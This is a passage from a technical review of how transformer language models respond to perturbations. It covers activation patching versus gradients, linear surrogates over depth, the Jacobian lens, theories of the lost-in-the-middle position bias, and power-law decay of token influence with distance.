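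The error rises for large pushes, which suggests that the researchers passed on the linear prediction, since passing on the full measured change would give no error apart from rounding. In the x²/2 example, passing on the linear prediction gives an error of 26% for a push of 0.5 and 5% for a push of 0.1.

Both runs use the real, nonlinear model after the middle layer, so a low error shows only that the layers between the perturbation and the middle layer respond almost linearly to a perturbation of this size.

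### From Spain to France

The last set of experiments used larger changes that came from real prompts. Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez took 20 pairs of prompts, such as "The capital of Spain is" and "The capital of France is". For each pair, they subtracted one stream vector at the final token from the other and added ε times the difference to the first run. In the Spain and France example, they measured the change in the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Madrid".

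The test in GPT-2 small changed activations after the eleventh of 12 layers. The gradient predicted the effect well for most pairs, and the median relative error stayed small across the tested amplitudes. This is better evidence for ordinary patching than the earlier tests, because the change at ε = 1 is a full patch. But the effect was also easier to predict at this site, because the change passed through only one more layer and the final normalisation, with few further nonlinearities.

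They then repeated the full patch at every layer of GPT-2 small and medium. The patch had little effect in early layers, but its effect rose sharply near the end of both networks.

The set-up explains both ends of this curve. Both prompts end with "is", so if the country names take up the same number of tokens, the two final-token vectors are identical before the first layer and their difference is zero. After the last layer, adding the full difference turns one final vector into the other, so it must produce the other prompt's logits. The new information is in the shape of the curve between these ends, which shows roughly by which layer the final token has gathered the information about the country.

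The curve is therefore consistent with early patches transferring an answer. If each country is a single token, replacing the vector for "Spain" with the vector for "France" before the first layer turns the Spain prompt into the France prompt. Patching each token at each layer would show the information moving from the country token to the final token.

The patches also changed the new capital's rank among all tokens in the vocabulary. In GPT-2 medium, the new capital usually ranked about as high as it did on its own prompt, and it often came first. Results varied more in GPT-2 small, although the capital sometimes ranked higher in the patched run than on its own prompt. Control directions generally had weaker and less consistent effects, so the patches' size alone does not explain their success.

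Every prompt in the study has a capital city as its answer, which is short, familiar and fits in one final token. The results may not carry over to tasks where the model has to combine several facts or where many positions contribute to the answer.

### A model of depth with 32 numbers

Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez also calculated blocks of the Green's function. Between neighbouring layers at the same token, the largest entries lay on the diagonal, as expected from the skip connection. In blocks from the first layer to the last token of the final layer, the energy (the sum of squared entries) was spread over many entries, so keeping only the largest entries would lose much of the response.

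A matrix with this property can still be simple. For example, if all its entries are equal, its energy is spread as evenly as possible, but it responds to only one direction. To find out whether a few directions are enough, we have to choose the directions before discarding anything.

Nettasinghe and Joseph did this for disturbances at the last token of a prompt. They used ten collections of text with two classes each, such as toxic and non-toxic comments or positive and negative reviews. At each depth, they averaged the last-token vectors of each class, then rescaled the difference between the two averages to length 1 to get a concept direction v.

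They then built a small linear model, or surrogate, in three steps:

1. Run a prompt and freeze the vectors at all other tokens. For each layer, find the Jacobian A from the last token's vector before the layer to its vector after.
2. Choose 32 directions at each depth. The first is v, and the other 31 come from pushing earlier layers along their concept directions and following the result through averaged Jacobians.
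3. Keep only the part of A that connects the 32 directions before a layer to the 32 after it. Call this smaller matrix Ā, and call the surrogate's response to a unit push along v before layer k B̄(k).

The final score is the last vector's component along the last concept direction. If C is the row of numbers that reads off this component, the predicted gain from a push before layer k is

g(k) = C Ā(L−1) ⋯ Ā(k+1) B̄(k)

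with the layers numbered from 0 to L−1. The gain is the change in the final score per unit of push. It has the same form as the sensitivity calculation in the two-layer example, but with most directions missing.

The reduction can miss part of the gain, as an example with a stream of two numbers shows. Suppose both layers have a Jacobian with rows (1.1, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.9), and v is (1, 0) throughout. A surrogate that keeps only v predicts a gain of 1.1² = 1.21 over two layers. The true gain is 1.27, because the first layer moves part of the disturbance into the other direction and the second layer moves some of it back, adding 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. Nettasinghe and Joseph chose their 31 extra directions to capture such indirect contributions, and these directions predicted the gains better than random ones did.

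To test the surrogate, they added and subtracted 0.1 times v before each layer of the full model and measured the final score on new prompts. The Spearman correlation compares the predicted and measured rankings of layers, and equals 1 when the order is the same. The Pearson correlation compares the shapes of the predicted and measured curves.

| Model | Layers | Numbers in the stream vector | Mean Spearman | Mean Pearson |
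|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 12 | 768 | about 0.77 | about 0.68 |
| GPT-2 medium | 24 | 1,024 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| GPT-2 large | 36 | 1,280 | 0.995 | 0.997 |

In GPT-2 large, 32 directions are only 2.5% of those available, so the agreement is impressive. The surrogate also reproduced gain curves with broad plateaus and several rises and falls. But a high Spearman correlation is less impressive for tasks where gain rises steadily with depth, because simply predicting that gain increases with depth would also get the order right.

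The way of measuring gain also favours a linear model, because subtracting the response to a negative push from the response to a positive one removes the quadratic part. In the x²/2 example, a single push of 0.1 gives a slope that is 16% too high, but combining pushes of 0.1 and −0.1 reduces the error to 1%. Neither correlation would show whether the predictions were all too large by the same factor.

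Freezing the other tokens introduces no error here, because the causal mask already prevents the last token from affecting earlier ones. Multiplying the full Jacobians would give the exact first-order gain for each prompt, so the experiment mainly tests how much of that gain survives the reduction to 32 directions and whether it carries over to new prompts. The experiment covers only propagation through depth, not how a disturbance moves between tokens.

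One backward pass through the full model would give the gains at all layers without any reduction, but Nettasinghe and Joseph do not compare their surrogate with this calculation. The surrogate's advantage over a gradient would have to come from describing many prompts or interventions at once, or from showing which few directions matter.

The paper describes the improvement with size as a scaling principle, but three sizes of one old model family are weak evidence for that. Most of the improvement comes between the medium and large models, and not every dataset follows the trend. The tests did not include the largest GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion parameters. The paper suggests that larger models may respond more regularly because their representations are more redundant, but says that its results do not prove this.

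The surrogate can also be used to design a set of pushes. If the energy of the set is the sum of the squared pushes, the lowest-energy pushes that reach a target are proportional to their gains, as with the smallest patch in the two-token model. For gains of 0, 0, 1 and 2 at four layers and a target of 1, these pushes are 0, 0, 0.2 and 0.4, with an energy of 0.2. Equal pushes of 1/3 at all four layers reach the same target with an energy of 0.44, about 2.2 times as much.

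In GPT-2 large, pushes chosen this way always used the least energy or tied for the least. Equal pushes at every layer typically took two to five times as much, and pushing only before the last layer often took about ten times as much. Linear response was therefore good enough to plan small interventions in the full model. But the target shift in the final concept score was at most 0.2, and the experiment did not test whether the model's text would change. Exact gradients, which don't need the surrogate, would also give a near-optimal plan.

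### Why an exact reconstruction does not predict responses

*Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) appears to offer much stronger evidence of linearity. For a given prompt, Golden calculates one matrix per input token. Multiplying each token's initial vector by its matrix and adding the results reproduces the model's final vector almost exactly. This works in several model families, including a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.3. A later version of the paper, *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, reports a relative error below 10⁻¹³.

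The method writes every operation as a multiplier times an input. Attention multiplies vectors by weights, normalisation multiplies a vector by one over its size, and common activation functions multiply their input by a factor that depends on it. Golden computes the detached Jacobian by holding these multipliers fixed at their values from the actual run and differentiating only the rest.

Holding the multipliers fixed does not give the derivative of the model, because a real disturbance also changes the multipliers. For example, a model that applies x²/2 twice can be written as multiplying its current value x by x/2 at each step. Starting from 1, the multipliers are 0.5 and 0.25, and multiplying the starting value by both gives the correct output, 0.125. But if the starting value rises by 0.01, the fixed multipliers predict a change of 0.00125 in the output, about a quarter of the true change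 of 0.0051. The derivative predicts 0.005.

On a graph of output against input, the detached multiplier is the slope of the line from the origin to the current point, while the derivative is the slope of the tangent at that point. Only the tangent follows the curve nearby. Golden states that the reconstruction is accurate only at the exact input and that each prompt needs new matrices.

The tiny error at one point also does not show that the network is simple, because there is always a matrix that maps a given nonzero vector to another given vector. The structure of the matrices is more informative. Golden found that they act mainly on a few directions, many of which correspond to words in the prompt or to plausible continuations.

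Golden justifies detaching the multipliers by noting that the ordinary Jacobian times the input does not reproduce the output. This mismatch is not evidence against linear response, because a derivative predicts changes in the output and need not reproduce its total value.

Freezing multipliers can still help to predict the effects of large patches. If the starting value in the example falls from 1 to 0, the output falls by 0.125, exactly as the detached multiplier predicts, while the derivative predicts a fall of 0.5. The alternative that Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested freezes much the same quantities, including the attention weights and the normalisation scale factor. It predicted the effects of full patches far better than the gradient did.

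A result in *Whose Effect Is It?* suggests part of the reason. Swapping a whole internal state kept 0.90 of its effect when the attention weights were frozen, so a method that ignores changes in attention may lose little on such patches. It also avoids some of the gradient's errors, but it would still give the wrong Green's function.

### Newer and larger models

GPT-2 is small by current standards, but tests on newer models do not clearly show that gradients become more accurate with size. On questions about facts, Zhang and Wang found that the average error for the most important attention heads was 52% in Gemma 2 2B and 61% in Gemma 2 9B. On the name task, the error was 15% in Qwen2.5 1.5B and 20% in Llama 3.1 8B.

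These figures are evidence against a general claim that larger models behave more linearly. They do not contradict Nettasinghe and Joseph, who used small perturbations at the last token, whereas Zhang and Wang patched attention heads with full-size changes.

Anthropic has used first-order responses in a much newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, which averages the derivative of the final stream with respect to an earlier layer over 1,000 prompts and over the current and later tokens. Multiplying a middle-layer vector by this average and converting the result to scores gives a list of words the vector tends to make the model say. When the researchers asked Claude to count to five and introspect, the list included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer.

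The lens shows that averaged response functions can be useful, but it does not test linear response on any particular prompt. It multiplies a whole vector, not a small change, by a matrix averaged over runs. When the researchers suppressed the components of the stream that the lens identified, the model could still write fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning. The components therefore matter, but suppressing them was not a small perturbation either.

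Even the average may be more useful in some models than in others. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, a forum post by a self-described beginner, compared the Jacobian lens with the older logit lens, which applies the model's final matrix directly to earlier layers. The Jacobian lens was worse at predicting the model's next token at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. The post used far fewer texts than Anthropic did, and the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2, so this is weak evidence about newer models.

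*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) explains how averaging Jacobians over prompts can hide effects. If a perturbation in some direction changes the output by +1 on half the prompts and −1 on the other half, its average effect is zero, although it matters on every prompt. The paper shows that in four open language models, the average Jacobian can look quite different from the individual Jacobians.

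The strength of a direction in the lens is provably the product of three numbers: the average size of its response, the consistency of that response across later tokens, and its consistency across prompts. For example, a direction with an average response of 2 and a consistency of 0.5 on both counts has a strength of 0.5, so it ranks below a direction with an average response of 1 and perfect consistency, which has a strength of 1.

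Like Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez, Ostrow and colleagues treat depth as time and token position as space. They tested their theory on a small transformer trained on artificial sequences generated by hidden states that move around a ring. The longer a hidden state persists, the longer a token remains useful for later predictions, which should strengthen the corresponding direction in the lens. Faster movement around the ring should weaken that direction, because the response then changes from one token to the next. The trained transformer behaved as predicted, and they could work out the approximate order of its directions in advance from the data-generating process.

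## An exactly solvable case: uniform attention with skip connections

Language models often find a fact more easily near the beginning or end of a long prompt than in the middle. Nelson Liu and colleagues discovered this "lost in the middle" effect in 2023. According to *Lost in the Middle, and In-Between* (2024), they asked a question, supplied many documents and varied the position of the document that contained the answer. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by more than 20 percentage points when they moved that document to the middle, according to *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026).

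One possible explanation is that the transformer architecture gives tokens in the middle less influence on the prediction. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) derives a formula for this influence in an untrained transformer. The formula gives the last token's response to each earlier token, up to a constant factor, so there is no need to differentiate a network.

### Averaging over earlier tokens

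In an untrained model, the queries and keys that determine the attention weights are random, so on average position i gives an equal weight of 1/i to itself and to each earlier position. Chowdhury replaces the attention in every layer with a matrix M that has these weights as its entries. This matrix, known as the Cesàro matrix, turns a list of numbers into their running averages.

For three tokens, M has the rows (1, 0, 0), (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). After one such layer without a skip connection, token 3 responds equally to all three tokens. After two layers, its responses are the last row of M²:

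- to token 1: 1/3 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) = 11/18
- to token 2: 1/3 × (1/2 + 1/3) = 5/18
- to token 3: 1/3 × 1/3 = 2/18

Token 1 has the most influence because its signal can reach token 3 through any position, whereas token 3's original signal can only stay where it is.

If attention multiplies the signal by a gain γ, a layer with a skip connection has the response matrix I + γM, and each of its rows adds up to 1 + γ. Dividing by 1 + γ changes all responses by the same factor and gives

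N = (1 − α)I + αM, with α = γ/(1 + γ)

Here α is the share of the signal that passes through attention. For α = 1/2, two layers give N² = (I + 2M + M²)/4, whose last row is (23/72, 17/72, 32/72). The middle token now has the least influence, so the profile is already U-shaped with three tokens.

### Long prompts and many layers

For a long prompt, let x be the position as a fraction of its length, so that the last token is at x = 1. Without skip connections, we can trace the signal backwards from there. A layer at position y draws equally on everything between 0 and y, which amounts to multiplying the position by a random number between 0 and 1. After H layers, the position is the product of H such numbers, and its probability density is

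ρ(x) = (ln(1/x))^(H−1) / (H−1)!

One layer gives a flat influence profile. Two layers give a profile of ln(1/x), where x is the fraction of the way through the prompt. This is 2.3 a tenth of the way through, 0.69 halfway and 0 at the end. Each layer increases ln(1/x) by 1 on average, so after 24 layers a typical x is around e^(−24). In a prompt of 2,048 tokens, that distance is far less than the width of one token, so nearly all the influence is concentrated on the first token.

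With skip connections, the formula becomes

ρ(x) = (1−α)^H δ(1−x) + Σ C(H, r) α^r (1−α)^(H−r) (ln(1/x))^(r−1) / (r−1)!

where r runs from 1 to H. It counts the layers in which the signal passes through attention, and C(H, r) is the number of ways to choose those layers. The powers of α and 1−α give the share of the signal that takes each such path, and the last factor is the earlier formula for r layers. The delta function is a spike at the last token, from the signal that uses the skip connection in every layer.

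This is a Dyson series, and we can sum it because every layer has the same matrix M. All paths with the same number of attention steps contribute equally, so for 24 layers, about 17 million paths reduce to 25 terms.

### How large is the spike?

Chowdhury describes the spike as being of order one, and the middle of the prompt as a dead zone of order 1/(H−1)!. Neither description holds in general. The spike has weight (1−α)^H, which for 24 layers and α = 1/2 is about 6 in 100 million. It is of order one only if α is around 1/H or smaller. For 24 layers, the formula divides the influence as follows:

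| α | Last token | First tenth of the prompt | Middle eight tenths | Last tenth, including the last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/24 | 36% | 15% | 45% | 40% |
| 1/10 | 8% | 43% | 47% | 10% |
| 1/2 | 0.000006% | 99.9% | 0.1% | almost 0 |

With α = 1/24, both ends of the prompt have clearly more than an equal share of the influence. With α = 1/2, the last token still has more influence than its neighbour, but almost all the influence belongs to the start. In a prompt of 2,048 tokens, the first token alone has roughly 80%. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) makes the same criticism, that at any fixed α above zero, the spike at the last token vanishes as layers are added, and the right arm of the U is only one token wide.

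The factor 1/(H−1)! applies to paths that go through attention in nearly every layer. Without skip connections, the density halfway through the prompt is about 10^(−26) times that of an even spread. Skip connections raise this ratio to about 10^(−4) for α = 1/2 and 0.5 for α = 1/24, in addition to creating the spike.

The formula leaves out several parts of a real network:

- It omits the feed-forward layers. Their input already contains the attention output, so they can change the effect of mixing.
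- It omits normalisation, and with it any change in α from layer to layer.
- It holds the attention weights fixed. Chowdhury argues that attention scores approach zero in wide untrained networks, but with the usual initial weights their spread does not depend on the width. The weights are therefore equal only on average.
- It treats attention's effect on the vectors as a single number, γ.

The last simplification can have a large effect. Untrained layers have different random matrices, so signals that take different paths arrive pointing in unrelated directions, and we should add the squares of their sizes, not the sizes themselves. In the three-token example, this changes the shares by less than two percentage points. But with 24 layers, 2,048 tokens and α = 1/2, the formula gives the first token more than ten million times the influence of the last, and adding squares reduces that ratio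 to a few thousand.

### Untrained and trained models

Chowdhury tested the formula on Qwen2-0.5B, a 24-layer language model, after giving it random weights. For prompts of 2,048 tokens, he summed all the logits at the last position and calculated the sensitivity of this sum to each token's initial vector. The measured profile had the predicted U-shape, and its Spearman correlation with the theory was 0.99.

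That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because it depends only on how the tokens rank by influence. For every α above zero, the predicted influence falls steadily from the first token to the second-last. Only the last token's rank depends on α, and moving one token out of 2,048 from the bottom of the ranking to the top changes the correlation by about 0.003. The test therefore supports the predicted decline in influence after the first token, but it would have given almost the same result for a theory without skip connections.

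Chowdhury also reports a Wasserstein distance of 0.02, which measures how far influence would have to move along the prompt to turn one profile into the other. This distance does depend on the amounts of influence, and so on α. Chowdhury calls α a fitted parameter but doesn't give its value, so it is hard to judge how much the fit contributed.

The experiment is more convincing about position encodings. Many models, including Qwen2, use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to its position. Some researchers attribute the lost-in-the-middle effect to RoPE because it tends to weaken attention between distant tokens. In an untrained model, however, the queries and keys are random and remain so after rotation, so RoPE should make no difference. Chowdhury removed it and got nearly the same profile (Spearman correlation 0.99). Untrained GPT-2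 models, which encode positions differently, also had U-shaped profiles.

He then compared the untrained Qwen2 with the trained version on 200 texts from a question-answering dataset. The U-shape remained after training, and the ratio between its highest and lowest points grew from about 100 to about 1,000. The trained model's curve also had sharp local peaks. When Chowdhury joined 300-token excerpts from different documents without separators, peaks appeared at the boundaries, so the model had learned to respond to changes in content.

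Chowdhury concludes that training fails to overcome a shape set by the architecture. The similarity between the profiles doesn't establish this, since training could produce a U-shape on its own. In the trained model, the rise at the end covers the last 10–15% of tokens, a width the formula cannot produce for any α. Something else, such as learned attention to recent words, must cause most of that rise.

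He also trained a new copy of the model for 100 steps. The valley remained and became deeper relative to the last token. He attributes this to small gradients, which he says make the model learn slowly about the middle of the prompt. But a transformer uses the same weights at every position and learns to predict the next token at every position. A token in the middle of a training text is therefore the most recent one for the prediction that follows it. At most, the small gradients would slow down learning to use distant tokens, and 100 steps are too few to show the eventual effect.

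### Mixing weights from trained models

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, had already studied attention without skip connections. They describe the causal mask as a graph with arrows from each token to the later tokens that can attend to it. Their theorem also covers learned attention, under conditions that keep every attention weight above a minimum ε. Each layer then passes at least a share ε of the remaining influence to the first token, where it stays because the first token attends only to itself. With ε = 0.01, for example, token 2 has at most 37% of the influence after 100 layers, and token 3 at most 13%. In the limit of infinite depth, the first token has all the influence.

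Encodings that favour nearby tokens delay this collapse. One kind lowers each attention score by m per token of distance. Wu and colleagues find that after t layers, influence peaks about t/(e^m − 1) tokens back from the current one. For m = 0.8, the peak is fewer than two tokens back after 2 layers and about 20 after 24 layers.

Real models do not show the full collapse. Herasimchyk and colleagues explain this by restoring the skip connections, with a separate attention share λ for each layer. They prove that, under similar conditions, influence collapses onto the first token if and only if the sum of the λ's grows without limit. At finite depth, the causal mask shifts influence towards the start, while skip connections and encodings that favour recent tokens shift it towards the end. These effects do not guarantee a U-shape. Herasimchyk and colleagues give a three-token example in which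 the middle token has the most influence. Huan and Yuan (2026), in *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers*, reach a similar conclusion for a model with continuous depth. Skip connections can carry sensitivity at the end of the prompt back to the input, but they do not create that sensitivity.

To predict the profiles of ten trained models with 3 to 176 billion parameters, Herasimchyk and colleagues estimated each λ from the sizes of the residual stream and the attention output. They multiplied the layers' mixing matrices and compared the result with the average sensitivity of the predicted token's probability to each input token. In all 30 combinations of model and text collection, the measured shares gave the best match:

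| Share passing through attention | Mean distance from measured influence |
|---|---|
| 1 in every layer, as in Wu and colleagues' theorem | 0.62 |
| 1/2 in every layer | 0.60 |
| Measured separately for each layer | 0.09 |

The distances are Wasserstein distances as a fraction of the 256-token prompt. Skip connections with a fixed share of 1/2 are barely better than no skip connections, as the earlier table for 24 layers suggests.

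Chowdhury objects that shares measured in trained models cannot separate the effect of the architecture from what the model has learned. The objection is fair, especially for the models with RoPE, for which Herasimchyk and colleagues also used average attention patterns. For models with a fixed distance penalty, they removed all content from attention and still got a close match. *A Structural Theory* therefore shows that a few averages can predict a trained model's influence profile, but not that the profile existed before training.

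*Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) objects to the whole approach because attention weights show how a model routes information, not how much a token affects the prediction. The comparison with sensitivities answers much of this objection. Herasimchyk and colleagues also erased one input token at a time and measured the change in the predicted token's logit. The results had a mean distance of 0.10 from their prediction, while the two ways of measuring influence differed from each other by 0.06.

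In their most demanding test, they multiplied the attention output in every layer of six models by 0.8 or 1.2, after predicting how the influence of the first and last 26 tokens would change. The predicted direction was right in all 24 comparisons, although four of the changes were too small to distinguish from zero. The predicted sizes were less accurate. In a 7-billion-parameter BLOOM model with attention output multiplied by 0.8, the first 26 tokens lost 0.74 percentage points of influence rather than the predicted 1.21.

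This comes closer than the earlier tests in GPT-2 to what response theory does in physics. Measurements from ordinary forward runs predict the sensitivities, which are measured separately, and how they will change when attention becomes weaker. The original model's gradients give its current sensitivity profile exactly, but by themselves they don't predict that change.

### Influence and retrieval accuracy

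The lost-in-the-middle effect is an effect on accuracy, and none of these theories predicts accuracy. The measured sensitivities are also averages over many texts. A model can have low average sensitivity to the middle of its prompts and still attend strongly to the middle when the answer is there. Chowdhury acknowledges that sensitivity does not directly measure retrieval, yet in his conclusion he calls the effect a structural inevitability. Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the connection to future work.

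The two can differ widely in recent models. Li and colleagues placed the answer at five positions among 20 documents. In English, accuracy at the best and worst positions differed by 6.8 percentage points for the small Qwen3-1.7B and 2.1 for GPT-5.2. Most models still did somewhat better when the answer was near the beginning or end. Accuracy varied even less with position when models reasoned at length before answering. But the other documents were chosen at random, which probably made them easy to ignore.

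Large failures still appear in harder tests. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) tested nine models on school-level maths problems placed among other solved problems in contexts of about 8,000 tokens. With the problem in the middle, a Qwen model solved 4% and Kimi k2.5 solved 40%. Adding a second copy in the middle did not help Qwen but raised Kimi to 92%. Adding a second copy at the end instead brought all nine models to within 4 percentage points of their accuracy with the problem at the end alone, so the failures were due to position rather than an inability to solve the problems. The causal mask and skip connections can't easily explain the differences between models, because all the models have them.

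Training data is another possible explanation. Wu and colleagues trained small attention-only networks to look up the label of an item in a list. When the answer was equally likely to be anywhere, deeper networks favoured the start. Accuracy was U-shaped only when the training answers were at the two ends. *Lost in the Middle* (2025) found that models favoured the start when trained on tasks requiring long-term recall, and the end when trained on tasks weighted towards recent items. Training on both produced the U-shape. The causal mask strengthened the preference for the start.

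Further training can also weaken any tendency to neglect the middle of the context that the architecture may create. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) tracked Hunyuan-A13B as it trained on longer texts. At first the model was worst at retrieving a sentence placed 30% to 80% of the way through the context, but this weakness shrank substantially as training continued.

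## How influence decays with distance in trained language models

Several groups have measured how a trained model's response to a token depends on how far back the token is in the text, and asked whether it falls exponentially or has a long tail. Numerical analysts ask the same question about the Green's functions of differential equations, because a long tail makes an equation much harder to solve with purely local methods.

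### Long tails and coarse grids

A string stretched between two fixed ends forms a V when its middle is pushed down, so a point halfway between the push and one end moves half as far as the middle. This response to a push at one point is the string's Green's function, and it has a long tail that extends over the whole string. If the string rests on a bed of springs instead, the springs absorb the push and the displacement shrinks exponentially with distance from the push.

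A computer can calculate the shape by dividing the string into 1,000 pieces and repeatedly setting the height of each point to the average of its neighbours' heights, plus a correction for any push there. Each sweep moves information by one point, so the effect of the push takes 500 sweeps to reach the ends. The broadest errors take about 200,000 sweeps to shrink by a factor e. If the springs make the displacement shrink by a factor e every five points, even the slowest errors shrink by a factor e every 50 sweeps, and the local method works well.

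For problems with long tails, multigrid and domain-decomposition methods add a coarse version of the problem. A grid with only every hundredth point carries the push to the ends in five steps, and sweeps on the fine grid then fill in local detail. *Hierarchical Attention via Domain Decomposition* (Köhler and Rheinbach, 2026) proposes an attention mechanism based on one such method, which combines corrections on small overlapping regions with a coarse level that carries long-range information.

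Standard attention compares every token with every earlier one, so the computation it requires grows with the square of the text's length. A model could ignore distant tokens and lose little if influence fell exponentially with distance, but if influence has a long tail, the model needs some way to reach those tokens, perhaps through coarse summaries.

### A power law in Pythia and Qwen

*How Token Influence Decays with Distance* (2026) looks for such a tail in Qwen2.5-0.5B and models from the Pythia family. Automatic differentiation gives the sensitivity of each next-token prediction to a small change in the initial vector of any earlier token. The profile G(r) is the median sensitivity at distance r, relative to the sensitivity at distance zero. On books from Project Gutenberg and Wikipedia articles from the WikiText-103 collection, it approximately follows

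G(r) = c + b(r + 1)^(−p)

Here c is a constant floor, b sets the size of the part that decays, and p sets how quickly that part falls. The fitted p was between 0.7 and 0.9, usually above 0.8. This curve fit the measurements much better than an exponential did.

To see what p = 0.8 means, set c = 0 and b = 1, and compare the result with an exponential that has the same values at distances 0 and 10:

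| Distance | Power law, p = 0.8 | Matched exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.147 | 0.147 |
| 100 | 0.025 | 5 × 10^(−9) |
| 1,000 | 0.004 | 5 × 10^(−84) |

A single token 1,000 positions back has little influence, but there are many distant tokens, and their combined influence depends on how their effects align as well as on the decay exponent. If the effects of the latest 1,000 tokens all push the prediction the same way, their sizes add. The nearest ten tokens then contribute 23% of the total, the next 90 contribute 30%, and the remaining 900 contribute 47%. If the effects point in unrelated directions, their squares add instead, and the nearest ten contribute 83% while the furthest 900 contribute only 3%.

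The floor c can matter as much as the exponent. If c were 0.01, it would account for most of the influence at distance 1,000, where the decaying part is only 0.004. Even if a power law fits better than a single exponential, the curve may not be a true power law, since a sum of exponentials with decay lengths of 5, 50 and 500 tokens could look much the same over this range.

In one control, shuffling the tokens destroyed the syntax and made the model's predictions much worse, but the power law remained. In a second control, models with random weights did not have the power law, so training creates it.

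### Other ways of measuring the decay

Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026), in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, also found that influence decays as a power law, with an exponent between about one half and two thirds. They measured influence by the gradient of the log-probability of the actual next word. Influence fell more slowly in larger models, and between a fifth and a third of it came from tokens more than 512 positions back.

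These exponents are lower than 0.8, but the two results may be compatible. Adding a floor of 0.5% to a power law with p = 0.8 lowers the average exponent between distances 10 and 1,000 to 0.63, so a fit that left out the floor would give a smaller exponent.

Derivatives describe the effect of tiny changes to a token's vector, and the changed vector may not correspond to any real word. In *Large language models transition from integrating across position-yoked, exponential windows…*, Skrill and Norman-Haignere (2023) instead fed 600-word passages to GPT-2 small, replaced one word with another that was plausible in context, and measured how much each internal unit's activity changed at later positions. Neuroscientists call the resulting curve an integration window and measure similar curves in the brain.

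The best fit was a mixture of a power law and an exponential:

c(r + 1)^(−a) + (1 − c) exp(−br)

Here c is the weight of the power law, not a floor. The median of c rose from 0.11 in the first layer to 0.27 in the eleventh, while the power law's exponent a fell from 1.02 in the third layer to 0.51 in the twelfth. Later layers therefore respond to words much further back. With c = 0.27, a = 0.5 and b = 0.7, roughly as in the later layers, the exponential part is larger than the power law only up to a distance of 2, and by a distance of 10 the power law is more than 100 times larger.

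In LLaMA, which is larger and newer than GPT-2, the weight again shifted towards the power law in later layers, but the decay rates changed little. An untrained network responded about equally to words at all distances. The exponent in GPT-2's last layer is close to those Maiorca and colleagues found with gradients, even though the word swaps were large changes and the responses came from internal units. This agreement suggests that the power law is not limited to infinitesimal changes.

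In one measurement, the influence of distant tokens on a masked diffusion model's predictions fitted an exponential slightly better than a power law (R² of 0.989 against 0.966). Masked diffusion models generate text by filling in hidden tokens, several at a time, using visible tokens on both sides. Sheriff (2026), in *End-to-End Guarantees for Masked Diffusion Models under Conditional Mixing*, replaced all visible tokens more than a distance d from a hidden token with tokens from an unrelated text and measured the average change in the model's prediction.

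But the decay slowed with distance. At first the change shrank by a factor of e over about 26 tokens, and later over about 81. A curve with a longer tail than an exponential would slow in the same way, and the measurements stopped at 64 tokens, so they provide little evidence about the range where such a curve and an exponential differ most. Sheriff's curve also gives the combined influence of all the text beyond d, whereas the other studies measured one token at a time.

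### How useful is distant text?

A model's sensitivity to a distant token shows how much that token can change a prediction, but not whether the change is an improvement. In *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language*, Barenholtz (2026) used language models to measure how much earlier text improves prediction. The experiment gives a model more and more of the text before a passage and records how much better it predicts the passage. It then repeats this with the added words in scrambled order and subtracts that improvement from the first. The difference is the benefit of word order, without the benefit of knowing the topic and vocabulary.

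This benefit fell roughly as 1/d between 10 and about 1,000 tokens, with an average exponent of 1.04 across ten collections of writing and speech from six language families. With an exponent of 1, the tokens 100 to 1,000 positions back contribute as much in total as those 10 to 100 back, because there are ten times as many of them and each contributes a tenth as much. Barenholtz measured the benefit in perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between. Using log-probabilities instead raised the average exponent to 1.18, which means each tenfold range contributes about a third less than the one before.

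DNA and protein sequences showed no comparable power law when tested with models trained on them. But both language models Barenholtz used were transformers, so the measurements capture only the benefit a transformer can extract.

The usefulness of word order therefore falls faster with distance than the sensitivities in the two gradient studies. These results are compatible because the topic of a distant paragraph can still help with prediction when its exact wording no longer does. The sensitivities include the topic's contribution, which Barenholtz subtracted.

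### Why shuffled text has the same decay

The decay persists after shuffling, so most of it must come from how the model treats position, regardless of the text. Shuffling should remove any decay caused by relations between the words in a prompt, because a verb's subject is then as likely to be 500 tokens away as 5. A model trained on ordinary text can learn that nearby tokens are usually the most useful, and continue to favour them when they no longer are.

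Barenholtz found something similar with sequences of random tokens. The models' perplexity fell roughly as a power of the context length, although no token helped to predict any other. Subtracting the result for scrambled sequences left almost nothing. The gradient profile is not corrected in this way, so it includes whatever the model does regardless of word order.

Maiorca and colleagues found the same kind of decay in Mamba and RWKV, two types of language model that have no attention and instead carry a running summary from token to token. Rotary position encoding, which can weaken attention between distant tokens, is therefore probably not the only cause. Like trained transformers, these models learned to predict ordinary text. The order of words in language may well cause the decay during training, even though the decay later appears on text without that order.

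One way to test this would be to train two identical models, one on ordinary text and one on the same text with its words shuffled. If word order is responsible, only the first should develop the power law. Shuffling a trained model's prompt would not be conclusive.

Influence depends on sentence boundaries as well as position. Skrill and Norman-Haignere joined five 12-word sentences and removed all punctuation and capitalisation. In the later layers of GPT-2, the influence of a swapped word still dropped at the boundary between sentences, so the model had detected the boundary without those cues. A profile averaged over ordinary texts hides these drops because sentences end at different distances from the swapped word.

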